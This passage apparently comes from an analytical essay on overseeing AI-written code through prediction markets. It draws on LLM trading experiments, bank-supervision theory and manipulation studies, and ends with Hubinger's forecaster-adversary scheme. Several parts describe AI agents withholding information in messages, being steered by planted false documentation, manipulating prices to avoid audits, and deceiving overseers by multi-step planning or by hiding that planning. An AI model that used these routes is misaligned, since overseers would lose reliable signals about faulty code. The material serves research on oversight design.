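| Hard | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very Hard | exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

At the Hard level, the first agent knows that its own fact is Yes and that there is a one-in-four chance that the other two are both Yes, so it sets the price at 0.25. If its fact had been No, it would have set the price at 0. The second agent can therefore infer that the first fact is Yes and raise the price to 0.50. The third agent then infers that the second fact is also Yes and raises the price to 1.

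The Very Hard level is a version of a well-known puzzle about people who can see one another's hats but not their own. Each agent knows every fact except one, which is the first fact for the first agent, the second for the second and the third for the third. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The first agent sees that the second and third facts are Yes. The contract pays only if the first fact is No, so the agent sets the price at 0.50. If it had seen two Nos, it would have set the price at 0. Everyone now knows that the second and third facts are not both No.
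2. The second agent sees that the first and third facts are Yes, and leaves the price at 0.50. If the third fact had been No, the second agent could have inferred that the second fact was Yes, and it would have known the answer for certain. The unchanged price therefore reveals that the third fact is Yes.
3. The third agent already knows that the first two facts are Yes. It now knows that all three are, so the contract will not pay, and it moves the price to 0.

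The third agent therefore has to learn something from a price that did not move. The models could describe the hat puzzle fairly accurately when asked directly, but none seems to have recognized it in the market.

### Separable securities

Economic theory predicts that the market will succeed at all four levels, because all four contracts are separable securities. A contract is separable if its price can never get stuck at an uninformative level, whatever the traders' starting beliefs. A price is stuck when every trader's own information leads it to expect exactly that price, even though the contract's value is still uncertain. The contract in the earlier example, where two agents each see one half of a program, is not separable because its price can get stuck at 0.50.

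The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that if a contract is separable, its price eventually reaches the true value in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no trader could gain by changing only its own strategy. This holds for any starting price and however much the traders care about future profits. Roughly, if the price is stuck at a wrong level, some trader has information that makes a trade profitable, so leaving the price there is not an equilibrium.

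There is a simple way to check that a contract is separable. For any price, it must be possible to give each trader a score for each thing it might know, so that the scores add up to a positive number whenever the contract is worth more than the price and to a negative number whenever it is worth less. At the Very Hard level, Galanis gives a trader −1 if it sees two Yeses, −10 if it sees two Nos and +4 if it sees one of each. These scores work for every price between 0 and 1:

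| Facts that are Yes | Traders' scores | Total | Contract pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | +4, +4, −1 | +7 | 1 |
| 1 | +4, +4, −10 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | −10, −10, −10 | −30 | 0 |

No such scores exist for the two halves of a program. Let the first agent score x₁ if it sees format X and y₁ if it sees format Y, and let the second score x₂ or y₂. The program works if and only if the formats match, so x₁ + x₂ and y₁ + y₂ must both be positive, while x₁ + y₂ and y₁ + x₂ must both be negative. But each pair of sums adds up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, which cannot be both positive and negative.

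When an overseer divides a program among several agents, a contract on whether the whole program works may not be separable if faults lie in how the parts fit together. The overseer could add a contract on a fact that only one agent can see, such as which format the first half uses. The agent with the other half can then learn the format from that contract's price and work out whether the halves match.

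### What the agents did

The theorem covers all four levels, so the poor results at the harder ones probably come from the traders' reasoning rather than from the contracts. Galanis notes that people in comparable experiments also rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

Some markets were also far less accurate than the medians. Galanis calls a market confidently wrong if its final price is more than 0.9 away from the truth. This happened in 5.8 per cent of Easy markets and 30.3 per cent of Very Hard ones. The agents started with £1,000 each and lost £46 on average. Total profits under the LMSR depend only on the first and last prices, so by that measure the average market ended further from the truth than it began. More capable teams had fewer confidently wrong markets, but their typical market was no more accurate.

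In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the time. The table gives the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

| Level | Four most capable teams, January | Frontier teams, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

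The newer models did better at every level except the hardest, where two thirds of their markets ended close to 0.50 and 10.4 per cent were confidently wrong. Galanis describes a price near 0.50 as harmless for a trader but unhelpful for anyone trying to learn from it. For the company in the audit example, such a price would still be better than a confidently wrong one. It is well below the level at which the company skips the early inspection, so the auditors would come.

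Letting the agents post public messages made no measurable difference, even though honest messages would have settled every market immediately. The agents' private notes averaged 84 words and their public messages 40. A language model compared the messages with the facts and found that they often left out what the agent knew. Agents were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end. However, the first agent in a six-round market makes its last trade in round 4, and it was hardly more open then, even though it no longer had anything to lose by being honest.

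The starting price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) had no detectable effect on average, but the test was too weak to rule one out. At the Very Hard level, the worst markets were even worse when they started closer to the truth, which is hard to explain. The average result looks more encouraging than that of the Manifold experiment, where false prices lasted for weeks. However, many Manifold markets had no active traders, whereas here every agent had to take its turn and knew part of the answer.

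Mixed teams of models did better than uniform teams only among the worst fifth of markets. This is weak evidence about diversity, because only four of the twelve teams were mixed. Galanis also measured diversity by the gap between the models' benchmark scores, and two models with very different scores may still make the same mistakes.

### When agreement helps and when it harms

The market simulation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of agreement among traders. The traders buy and sell a single asset whose true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 a third of the way through and falls to 90 two-thirds of the way through. Each language-model agent receives an estimate of the true value with some random error. The other traders are noise traders.

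As copies of a language model replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value for all three models tested. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but left the largest gap because it placed smaller orders in response to the same mispricing. Agreement among the copies helped in these markets because their estimates were roughly right, so they all pushed the price toward the true value.

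The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets with only language models, the average gap rose to five to seven times its level in a market with only noise traders. Only 42 per cent of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54 per cent of Haiku's and 68 per cent of Gemini's. All of their orders had done so when the comments were neutral. The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test was more like a deliberate attack than ordinary bad news. A developer could attempt something similar by writing false assurances into the documentation that every agent reads before it bets on the audit.

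In a separate test of seven models, the researchers compared the part of each model's trading that mispricing did not explain. The correlation was stronger between more capable models, but it was not significantly stronger between models from the same company than between models from different companies. These statistics are less certain than they appear, because all 21 pairs come from the same seven models. The unexplained part may also include sensible reactions to other news, so the correlation may not come only from shared errors.

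This is consistent with the finding that mixing models helps, because Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with different models, whereas the simulation study compared different models from one company with those from several. Together, the results suggest that an overseer should avoid using many copies of one model but should not assume that models from rival companies are independent. Choosing agents by their errors on past contracts would be better, but it takes many contracts if the agents are good. An agent that is wrong one time in twenty makes only two or three errors in 50 audits, too few to tell whether its errors coincide with another agent's. Programs with planted faults that are hard to find would provide more errors to compare.

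### Price bubbles and differences between copies

Copies of one model do not always behave alike. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a laboratory experiment from 2008 with language models in place of people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earned more the closer their forecasts came. The price depended on the forecasts themselves:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

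The 3 is the asset's dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. If all agents forecast 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's fundamental value. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a forecast far above the fundamental value is still nearly correct. The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate and could have calculated the fundamental value, but their instructions did not include the formula for the price.

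In markets of six copies of the same model, Gemini 3 Flash forecast a price of 60 every time. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in all 20 runs, with an average peak price of about 920. Five of the 15 models formed bubbles, as did five of the six groups of people in the original experiment. Some of the stronger models identified that experiment when asked about it, so their stable forecasts may partly reflect their training data.

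Copies of every model except Gemini 3 Flash made different forecasts in the same market. Whole markets of copies could also differ from one run to the next, as when Qwen3-32B formed a bubble in 6 of 15 runs with the same instructions. One run of an audit market among copies may therefore be a poor guide to the next. AI agents make it cheap to run the same market several times, and an overseer should distrust the price if the results vary widely.

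But differences between copies gave little protection against bubbles. In four of the five models that formed bubbles, the error of the average forecast was larger than the spread among the copies' forecasts. The agents disagreed about how far the price would rise, but most followed the trend.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, though only two of them had formed bubbles in markets made up only of their own copies. About half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, some after a long calm period. They tested only one market with six different models, so the proportion may not hold for others, but the result shows that a mixed market can be less predictable than a market of copies.

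The bubbles grew partly because agents that could work out the right value stopped using it. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both forecast about 60 when grouped only with copies of themselves. When either joined five Qwen3-14B agents, it started at 60, earned less than it could have with better forecasts, and then began to follow the trend. Gemini tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and earned more than they did, and bubbles in its markets rose and burst faster.

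These agents earned money by predicting the next price, whereas an audit contract pays according to the audit's result. An agent that can trade repeatedly may still bet on the next price, like the campaign worker who bought contracts before a doubtful poll came out. Letting each agent trade only once would remove that incentive. Galanis's shortest markets, in which each agent traded once, were about as accurate as the longer ones. But nobody could then correct a mistake by the last agent to trade.

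## Bank supervision guided by market prices

In the language-model markets, the answer to a question did not depend on the price. An overseer who acts on the price makes the answer depend on it. If the overseer sends in auditors when the price is low, and their findings lead to repairs, traders who expect the repairs will pay more for the audit contract, and the price may never fall low enough to trigger an audit. Economists have studied this problem in proposals for bank supervisors to act when the price of a bank's shares or debt falls. Bank supervision is the nearest human precedent for using a price as an oversight signal, because the supervisor watches an organisation too complex to inspect fully, outsiders may know things about it that the supervisor does not, and the supervisor can step in before it fails.

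### The case for watching bank prices

Supervisors rely mainly on periodic examinations of a bank's loans, accounts and management. *Market-Based Regulation and the Informational Content of Prices* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2006) estimates that US federal and state governments spent nearly $3 billion on supervising banks and similar institutions in 2005. Market prices cost supervisors almost nothing. Gary Stern, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued in 2001 that market prices also come from a very large number of people with their own money at risk and change almost continuously.

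Many of the proposals concern subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after it has repaid its depositors. The spread on this debt, the extra interest it pays over a government bond, rises when investors think the bank is more likely to fail. In 1999 the economist Charles Calomiris suggested that supervisors intervene whenever the spread reached a fixed level. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales made a milder proposal in 2009, in which a low enough market price triggers a stress test to find out whether the bank needs help.

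A fixed trigger can defeat itself, as Birchler and Facchinetti (2007) showed in *Self-Destroying Prophecies*. Suppose the supervisor forces any bank whose spread reaches 5 per cent to raise new capital, and this always saves the bank. Investors who expect the rescue have no reason to demand 5 per cent, so the spread stays below the trigger. But then no rescue comes and the bank may fail, which means investors should have demanded 5 per cent, so no spread is consistent with the rule.

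A weaker response avoids the paradox. Suppose the supervisor always halves the risk of failure it infers. If the spread is 3 per cent, investors expect roughly a 3 per cent chance of failure after the supervisor has acted. The supervisor can infer that the chance was 6 per cent beforehand and halve it to 3 per cent, as investors expected. The spread stays informative because a riskier bank is still riskier after the supervisor has helped it.

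### One price for two banks

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott developed the general theory in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2009). In a simple version of their model, a bank's shares are worth x dollars each if the supervisor does nothing, and traders know x exactly. Help from the supervisor adds 10 dollars to the value of a share. Helping is costly, so the supervisor wants to help only if x is below 50. If it could see x and always acted as it wished, prices would be as follows:

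| Condition x | Does the supervisor help? | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | yes | 45 |
| 45 | yes | 55 |
| 49 | yes | 59 |
| 51 | no | 51 |
| 55 | no | 55 |
| 65 | no | 65 |

As the bank's condition worsens from 51 to 49, the price rises from 51 to 59. Any price between 50 and 60, such as 55, can mean either a weak bank that is about to receive help or a sound one that the supervisor will leave alone. Goldstein describes the same problem for a company's board. A moderate share price may mean that traders expect the board to replace a bad chief executive, or that the chief executive is not bad enough to replace.

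A supervisor that knows only the price must follow the same rule for both banks if they trade at 55, and no rule makes both worth 55. If it always helps, the bank with x = 55 is worth 65, and if it never helps, the bank with x = 45 is worth 45. If it tosses a coin, the two banks are worth 60 and 50 on average. But if every condition had its own price, the supervisor could infer x from the price and act as it wished, and the two banks would trade at 55 again. Bond and colleagues conclude that no set of prices is consistent with the supervisor's behaviour. They suggest that in practice dealers would stop quoting prices for some banks because they would lose money at any price they quoted.

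The supervisor can resolve the ambiguity in the price if it has information of its own. Suppose an examination estimates x to within 4 dollars. If the estimate is 49, x is between 45 and 53, so the supervisor can't tell from the estimate alone whether the bank needs help. If the price is 55, x is either 45 or 55. Only 45 is consistent with both the estimate and the price, so x must be 45.

If the reading could be wrong by up to 6 dollars, a reading of 50 could come from either bank. The two conditions that share a price are always 10 dollars apart here, so the largest possible error must be less than 5 dollars, or half the benefit of the supervisor's help. With larger errors, there are again no consistent prices. This exact limit assumes that errors have a fixed maximum. If a reading could occasionally be wrong by any amount, it would never completely rule out either bank.

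Even a reading within the limit may be too imprecise if its largest error is close to half the benefit. Suppose traders expect the supervisor to help some banks just above the threshold by mistake. The prices of those banks rise, so banks whose conditions differ by less than 10 dollars can now have the same price. The supervisor cannot always tell them apart from its reading, so it makes the mistakes traders expected. Bond and colleagues found that a supervisor can give too much help in this way when it watches share prices, and too little when it watches debt prices. This is because shares gain value faster as a bank gets healthier, while the value of debt levels off once repayment is nearly certain.

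The difficulty disappears if intervention lowers the price. Suppose the supervisor sells off a weak bank's assets to pay its depositors, and this takes 10 dollars off the value of a share. A bank whose shares would be worth 49 dollars without intervention then trades at 39, while a bank whose shares are worth 51 still trades at 51. Each price corresponds to only one condition of the bank, so the supervisor needs no information of its own.

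In the audit market, suppose an early inspection leads to repairs that add 20 percentage points to a program's chance of passing, and the company wants to inspect whenever that chance would otherwise be below 80 per cent. A contract price of 90 cents could then mean that the program has a 90 per cent chance without an inspection, or that it has a 70 per cent chance and traders expect the company to inspect. Every price above 80 cents is ambiguous like this, although these are the prices at which the company planned to skip the inspection. To tell these cases apart, the company would need its own quick check of the program to be accurate to within 10 points. Unlike a bank supervisor, however, the company can keep an unrepaired copy of the program and have the contract pay according to whether that copy passes. The repairs would then not affect the price, but the auditors would have to examine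 both versions.

### Ways to separate the two banks

Bond and colleagues considered several other remedies. The supervisor can prevent the self-fulfilling mistakes by watching the prices of both shares and debt, or by publishing its own reading before trading starts. Neither remedy helps if the reading's errors can exceed half the benefit. Publishing the reading may also make it less accurate, because banks have less reason to cooperate with examiners if they expect the findings to be published.

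A prediction market on the supervisor's own decision lets the supervisor infer x, however poor the reading is. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if the supervisor helps the bank. If the share price is 55, a contract price of one dollar indicates that x is 45, and a contract price of zero indicates that x is 55. The supervisor's action must be public and easy to verify so that the contract can be settled. The result also assumes that both prices reflect everything traders know. In a thin market, the owners of a sound bank could buy the contract to make their bank look like one that needs help.

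The supervisor could also commit itself in advance to a rule based only on the price. To be consistent, the rule must produce a different price for every condition. For example, the supervisor could always help at prices below 50, never help above 60, and in between help with a probability that falls steadily from 1 to 0. For a bank whose condition x is between 40 and 60, the price p then satisfies

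p = x + 10 · (60 − p)/10

which gives p = x/2 + 30. A bank with x = 45 trades at 52.50 and has a 75 per cent chance of help, while one with x = 55 trades at 57.50 and has a 25 per cent chance. The price now identifies the bank, but the supervisor sometimes leaves a weak bank alone and sometimes pays to help a sound one. Bond and colleagues proved that any rule of this kind must depart from what the supervisor would prefer over a range of conditions at least as wide as the benefit, here 10 dollars. An overseer of AI systems could apply the same idea by inspecting at random, with a probability that falls gradually as the price rises.

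### When relying on the price makes it less informative

The discussion so far has assumed that the price reflects everything traders know. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, studied how the supervisor's use of the price affects whether traders act on their knowledge. They concluded that a government should sometimes commit to limiting its reliance on market prices.

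In Bond and Goldstein's (2011) draft of the same title, many traders each have an imperfect clue about a bank's condition, and they trade less when the risk is greater. The government estimates the bank's condition from the price and its own imperfect reading, and gives the bank k dollars more for each dollar the estimate falls. This help works like insurance for traders. If a trader buys on a favorable clue that turns out to be wrong, the government's reading will probably be low too, so the bank will receive more help and the trader will lose less. Traders therefore place larger orders based on their clues.

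Help that depends only on the price gives no such insurance, because traders can see the price and already know how much help to expect. Let w be the weight that the government gives its own reading when it estimates the bank's condition. Let v be the variance of a trader's remaining uncertainty about the bank, and g the variance of the error in the government's reading. Compared with a market where the government never intervenes, the informativeness of the price is

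(1 − kw) · v / ( (1 − kw)² · v + (kw)² · g )

Help shrinks a trader's expected gain by a factor of 1 − kw but shrinks the variance due to the bank's condition by a factor of (1 − kw)². The last term is the extra risk from errors in the government's reading.

Suppose k is 0.2, and the traders' aversion to risk and all the variances the model starts from are 1. If the government ignores the price, w is 0.5 and the price is about 7 per cent more informative than without intervention. If the government makes the best use of both the price and its own reading, w falls to about 0.32 and the gain is only about 5 per cent. Relying on the price therefore makes it only slightly less informative in this example, and Bond and Goldstein do not recommend ignoring the price. They show that giving the government's own reading slightly more weight than seems best at the time reduces accuracy very little and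 makes the price more informative. One way to do this, they suggest, is to appoint an official who is overconfident about their own information.

The result holds for moderate help, and Bond and Goldstein's calculations suggest that this includes k up to at least 0.3. With much stronger help, errors in the government's reading become the traders' main risk, and the result reverses. It also reverses when the government makes weak banks weaker, for example by closing them. The government's reading then adds to the traders' risk, so relying on the price makes it more informative, and a clear rule based on the price has an advantage.

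The two theories differ on whether a supervisor should publish its reading. In the earlier model, publication helps the supervisor interpret a price that already contains all the traders' information. In the later one, publication makes the price less informative when help is moderate, because the reading no longer insures traders against what they do not know. An overseer whose agents must spend money to learn about a program should probably give more weight to the second result, since the earlier model assumes the agents are already informed. Bond and Goldstein still favour publishing the policy goal, such as the level of financial health below which the government wants to help, because uncertainty about the goal adds risk without adding information.

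### What supervisors did with prices

In the early 2000s, US supervisors used market prices as one source of information among several. Bond and colleagues cite a 2003 survey in which Federal Reserve supervisors often used market data to form an overall opinion of a bank and judge the quality of its borrowers. A 2005 account of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, describes supervisors using prices to monitor banks between visits and decide what to examine more closely. In both agencies, some staff used prices much more than others.

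Supervisors were reluctant to promise a particular response. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2001 that large changes in a bank's spreads "can prompt more intensive monitoring of the institution". A Swiss supervisor told Birchler or Facchinetti, "I do not need a spring gun", meaning a gun that fires when somebody trips a wire.

Using a price to decide which banks to examine is more defensible than using it to decide which to help, because an examination provides the extra information that the theory requires. But examining only the banks with the lowest prices would be a mistake. In the earlier example, a bank priced below 50 certainly needs help, so the supervisor learns most by examining banks priced between 50 and 60.

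Studies of whether market prices add to what supervisors already know have had mixed results. Krainer and Lopez found in 2004 that market prices could forecast supervisors' downgrades of banks. Gilbert, Vaughan and Meyer found in 2003 that the prices of large certificates of deposit, a kind of savings deposit, added no information to supervisors' own monitoring model. Birchler and Facchinetti add that this evidence comes from a period when supervisors probably reacted little to prices, so it may not hold once traders expect a reaction.

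There is direct evidence that the prices of banks' securities reflect how investors expect the authorities to respond. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues found in 2001 that when a troubled bank did unexpectedly badly in an examination, the spread on its debt fell. Investors apparently thought the supervisor's likely action outweighed the bad news. Bond and Goldstein note that before the US government announced its support for Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Citigroup in the financial crisis, much of the trading in their securities was speculation about what the government would do.

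### Experiments in which traders try to change a decision

None of these theories includes a trader who wants the supervisor to make a mistake. *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2013) reports a laboratory test of that case, and Deck and colleagues' 2011 draft gives the details.

Eight traders bought and sold a contract that paid 100 if an event called Black occurred and nothing if White occurred. Each trader had a clue that was right two times in three. If n of the eight clues pointed to Black, the price that would combine them perfectly was

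100 / (1 + 2^(8 − 2n))

so five such clues implied a price of 80. Forecasters watched the trading, divided 100 units between Black and White, and earned more when they put more on the right event.

In one session, a manipulator took part in 16 of the 20 trading periods. The manipulator knew the right answer and had a third of all the cash in the market, four times as much as an ordinary trader. The experimenters paid the manipulator only for misleading the forecasters, not for trading profits. The manipulator could earn up to $12.50 per period if the forecasters put everything on the wrong event.

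In two sessions without manipulators, the correlations between the average price and the ideal price were 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators the correlation was 0.02, so the price was little use as a guide to the ideal price. Forecasters with previous experience did no better than guessing, and those without any did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their forecasts and the truth.

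This result is much worse than those of the earlier laboratory studies that found prices robust to manipulation, but Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulator. Manipulators in the earlier studies had less money and bore their own trading losses. The new manipulators always wanted forecasters to believe the opposite of the truth, which violates an assumption of Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators can improve prices. Hanson and Oprea also expect manipulators to lose money to other traders, but these manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70 per cent of the periods in which they were active, probably because they knew what the contract would pay. Each version of the experiment had only one session, so the behaviour of a few people may have had a large influence on the results.

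The standing orders remained more informative than the price. Manipulators took part in 57 per cent of trades but placed only 22 per cent of bids and offers. The number of bids minus the number of offers still differed significantly between Black and White periods, and the most successful forecasters followed it. A manipulator who knew this could also fake orders, as Navinder Sarao did.

### How suspicion affects decision-makers

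An overseer can also go wrong by distrusting a sound price. Choo and colleagues designed their experiment to separate this mistake from the damage that manipulators do to the price. Each of the 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers and ran for 14 periods. In every period, one of three states was true. Half the traders could rule out one false state and the other half could rule out the other, as in the 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter. The traders bought and sold three contracts, one for each state.

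The managers saw the price of every trade and then voted for one of three policies or the status quo. Each manager earned 400 units from the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 from either of the other two, and earned 100 from the status quo. A manager who cared only about average earnings should therefore have voted for a policy if it had more than a 62.5 per cent chance of being right. In some periods, two traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for a state that those two knew to be false.

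In half of the sessions, everyone learned at the start of each period whether there were manipulators. In the others, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that the chance of this was 50 per cent.

| | No manipulators, managers told | No manipulators, managers not told | Manipulators, managers told | Manipulators, managers not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price was for the true state | 92.9% | 95.2% | 75% | 68% |
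| Managers adopted the right policy | 92.9% | 76.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Votes for the policy with the highest price | 89.3% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Votes for the status quo | 2.4% | 13.1% | 10.7% | 20.5% |

The first two columns show the effect of suspicion alone. When managers did not know that the market was free of manipulators, prices were just as good a guide, but managers adopted the right policy much less often. If each manager's vote had decided the policy, the votes would have earned 237 units on average, while always following the highest price would have earned 374. The evidence is moderately strong, because the increase in votes for the status quo was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the fall in votes for the right policy fell just short of that level.

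Real manipulators made the true state harder to identify and led managers to make poor use of the information that remained. When managers knew that manipulators were present, 30 per cent of their votes went to a policy other than the one with the highest price, not counting votes for the status quo. Managers would have earned more by always choosing the status quo, and more still by always following the highest price. Manipulators earned an average of 605 to 667 units per period, compared with about 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen the right policy.

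Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who may trade, and telling decision-makers about the restriction so that they trust the price more. An overseer could also decide in advance how clear a price must be before acting on it. In markets with manipulators, the highest price matched the true state in 25 of the 28 cases where it was at least four times the next highest. Such a strict rule gives up much of the benefit when the market is sound. In markets without manipulators where managers did not know whether any were present, the rule would have earned 235 units on average, almost exactly what the managers earned by voting with that suspicion.

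## Proposals to oversee AI systems by a market price

Bank supervisors read prices from markets that exist for other reasons, and events eventually show whether a bank was sound. An overseer of AI systems would have to set up the market and find somebody to settle the contracts. Human auditors are the obvious choice for a large program, but an overseer that could audit every program would have little need for a market. The proposals therefore differ mainly in how they reduce the need for human judgement. Some audit only a sample of programs, while others rely on a person who has read the AI agents' arguments, or on an AI judge.

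### Auditing a sample of the programs

Suppose AI agents bet under the LMSR with b = 100 on a contract that pays one dollar if a piece of AI-written code is faulty, so a high price is now bad news. The true chance of a fault is 0.9, and the price is already 0.9. An agent that wants the code to look sound buys No shares until the price is 0.1. It pays 219.7 dollars for 439.4 shares, so it gains 219.7 dollars if the code is sound and loses the same amount if the code is faulty. If a human audit settles every contract, the agent's average loss in dollars is

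0.9 · 219.7 − 0.1 · 219.7 = 175.8

If auditors examine a random 5 per cent of programs and the market refunds every bet on the rest, the average loss is only 0.05 · 175.8, or about 8.8 dollars.

Refunds weaken the motive to correct a false price by the same factor. A second agent that knows the true chance expects to earn 175.8 dollars by moving the price back to 0.9 if auditors examine every program, but only 8.8 dollars if they examine 5 per cent. If reading the code costs 20 dollars of computing time, the agent can expect a profit only if auditors examine more than about 11 per cent of programs.

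The overseer can restore these incentives with more audits or a larger b. The table gives amounts in dollars, and its last two columns are totals for 1,000 programs, with every price opening at 0.5 and an assumed cost of $500 per audit.

| b | Audit rate | Average loss from the false price | Money needed to move the price | Cost of audits | Largest total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 175.8 | 219.7 | 500,000 | 69,315 |
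| 100 | 20% | 35.2 | 219.7 | 100,000 | 13,863 |
| 100 | 5% | 8.8 | 219.7 | 25,000 | 3,466 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 175.8 | 4,394 | 25,000 | 69,315 |

Raising b is much cheaper for the overseer here than auditing everything. The subsidy on each audited program is 20 times as large, but the overseer pays it on only a twentieth of the programs. But to correct one price, an agent must put up $4,394, which it usually gets back as a refund but will otherwise win or lose in full. Agents that have little money or dislike risk will leave the error uncorrected. Extra audits also find faults directly, which a larger subsidy does not.

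If an overseer mainly audits the programs that look worst, manipulators can avoid audits by lowering the price. Suppose auditors examine half of the programs priced above 0.5 and 2 per cent of the others. An agent that pushes a program's price down to 0.1 then faces only a 2 per cent chance of an audit, and loses about $3.50 on average. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a remedy in which every gain and loss is divided by the chance of an audit. At a 2 per cent chance, the stakes are 50 times as large and the average loss is again $175.80.

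The closest human precedent is the proposers' own project, in which traders bet on whether findings from about 3,000 social science papers would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. The wider research programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, planned only about 100 repeats with newly collected data and 150 with existing data, so traders had a reason to neglect findings they did not expect anyone to check. The markets were also thin. In the first round, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 findings, an average of fewer than six trades per finding.

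The prices were still informative. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares them with 37 completed replications and finds that they predicted the result correctly 73 per cent of the time. Groups that discussed the findings in a structured way, without a market, were right 68 per cent of the time. With so few replications, the difference is not evidence that the market was better.

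Trading programs have since taken part in similar markets. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained simple programs on the results of 402 earlier replications. The programs then traded under an LMSR, with and without people, on 30 findings whose replication results were not yet public. Markets that included people mostly matched or beat those with programs alone, except in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so chance could explain the exceptions. The design has two strengths for an overseer. Outside research settles the contracts, and people who read the papers bring information that programs trained on 41 measured features lack.

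### Settling a contract without an audit

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that needs no audit. Agents give forecasts one after another, and after each forecast the market ends with some fixed probability. When it ends, it pays all but a few of the agents according to how close their forecasts were to the last one. The last agent has seen the earlier forecasts and has information of its own, so its forecast can be used in place of the true outcome.

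This substitute works poorly when the agents make the same mistakes. If they have all overlooked a fault, the last forecast is wrong too, and the market rewards the others for matching it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls any market that settles on its own final price a "bubble without a fundamental value", since traders need only guess what later traders will say. The organisers of one replication market settled bets this way after the repeat studies took too long, and its prices had been right about 75 per cent of the time. But the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so the case is not evidence that settling on the final price works.

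*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes markets on the quality of language models. Traders submit evidence that can settle the contract, and the overseer learns the reasons behind the price. For code, an input that makes the program fail would be easy to verify. Evidence that a program is sound is harder to supply, because one successful test does not rule out a fault elsewhere.

### A forecaster and an adversary

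Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, replaces the auditor with a person who has read the arguments. The participants are two AI models, a forecaster and an adversary, and their rewards are training signals instead of money. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program is faulty, training goes as follows:

1. The forecaster predicts the probability that the person will give to Yes after reading all the arguments.
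2. The adversary sees this prediction and writes an argument meant to move it as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The forecaster reads the argument and makes a new prediction. The exchange continues until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
4. The person reads the arguments and states a probability. Training rewards the forecaster for predictions close to that figure, and rewards the adversary at each step for how far its argument moved the forecaster.

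The overseer then discards the adversary and asks the forecaster about new programs. The overseer could call in auditors when the forecaster gives a high probability of a fault. In Hubinger's analogy, the forecaster is a market maker and the adversary is a trader who can change a contract's value by revealing arguments. If the price is stable, no remaining argument would move it much.

The adversary has a strong motive to correct errors, because its reward is largest when the forecaster is furthest from what the evidence would lead the person to believe. It doesn't need money or a trading partner. But a persuasive falsehood brings the same reward as a correction that moves the forecaster equally far. Hubinger proposes to address this with cross-examination, in which each argument comes with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it. The adversary can question and inspect that copy in later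 rounds. Exposing a lie moves the forecaster a long way and so brings a large reward, and Hubinger hopes the adversary will learn that lies are eventually exposed.

The scheme also requires the adversary to maximize only the reward from its next step, a restriction Hubinger calls per-step myopia. Suppose evidence of a fault would move the forecaster's estimate from 0.5 to 0.9. An adversary that presents the evidence immediately earns 0.4. An adversary that plans ahead might first give a false reassurance that moves the estimate to 0.2, then refute that reassurance and present the evidence, earning 0.3 and then 0.7, for a total of 1.0.

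Hubinger regards the restriction as an advantage, because other proposals for safe AI also need some limit on planning and this one may be easier to check. The overseer only has to detect whether a model plans over several steps, not how far ahead it plans. Hubinger proposes that the forecaster help examine both models for such planning. But a forecaster that had begun to deceive the overseer could hide its own planning, so the overseer also needs tools that inspect the models directly. In Galanis's experiments, language models seemed unable to plan across rounds even when told to maximise their total payoff, but later models may not have this weakness.

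Critics in the discussion under Hubinger's post doubted that the training would settle on the right answer. In one example, the person wants to know how many of a large number of tossed coins show heads, can look at one coin per argument, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. An adversary that reveals random coins one at a time moves the person's estimate by half a head with each coin. If the forecaster learned to give the true total at the start, the adversary would earn nothing. The adversary therefore does better by sometimes withholding information to keep the forecaster uncertain.

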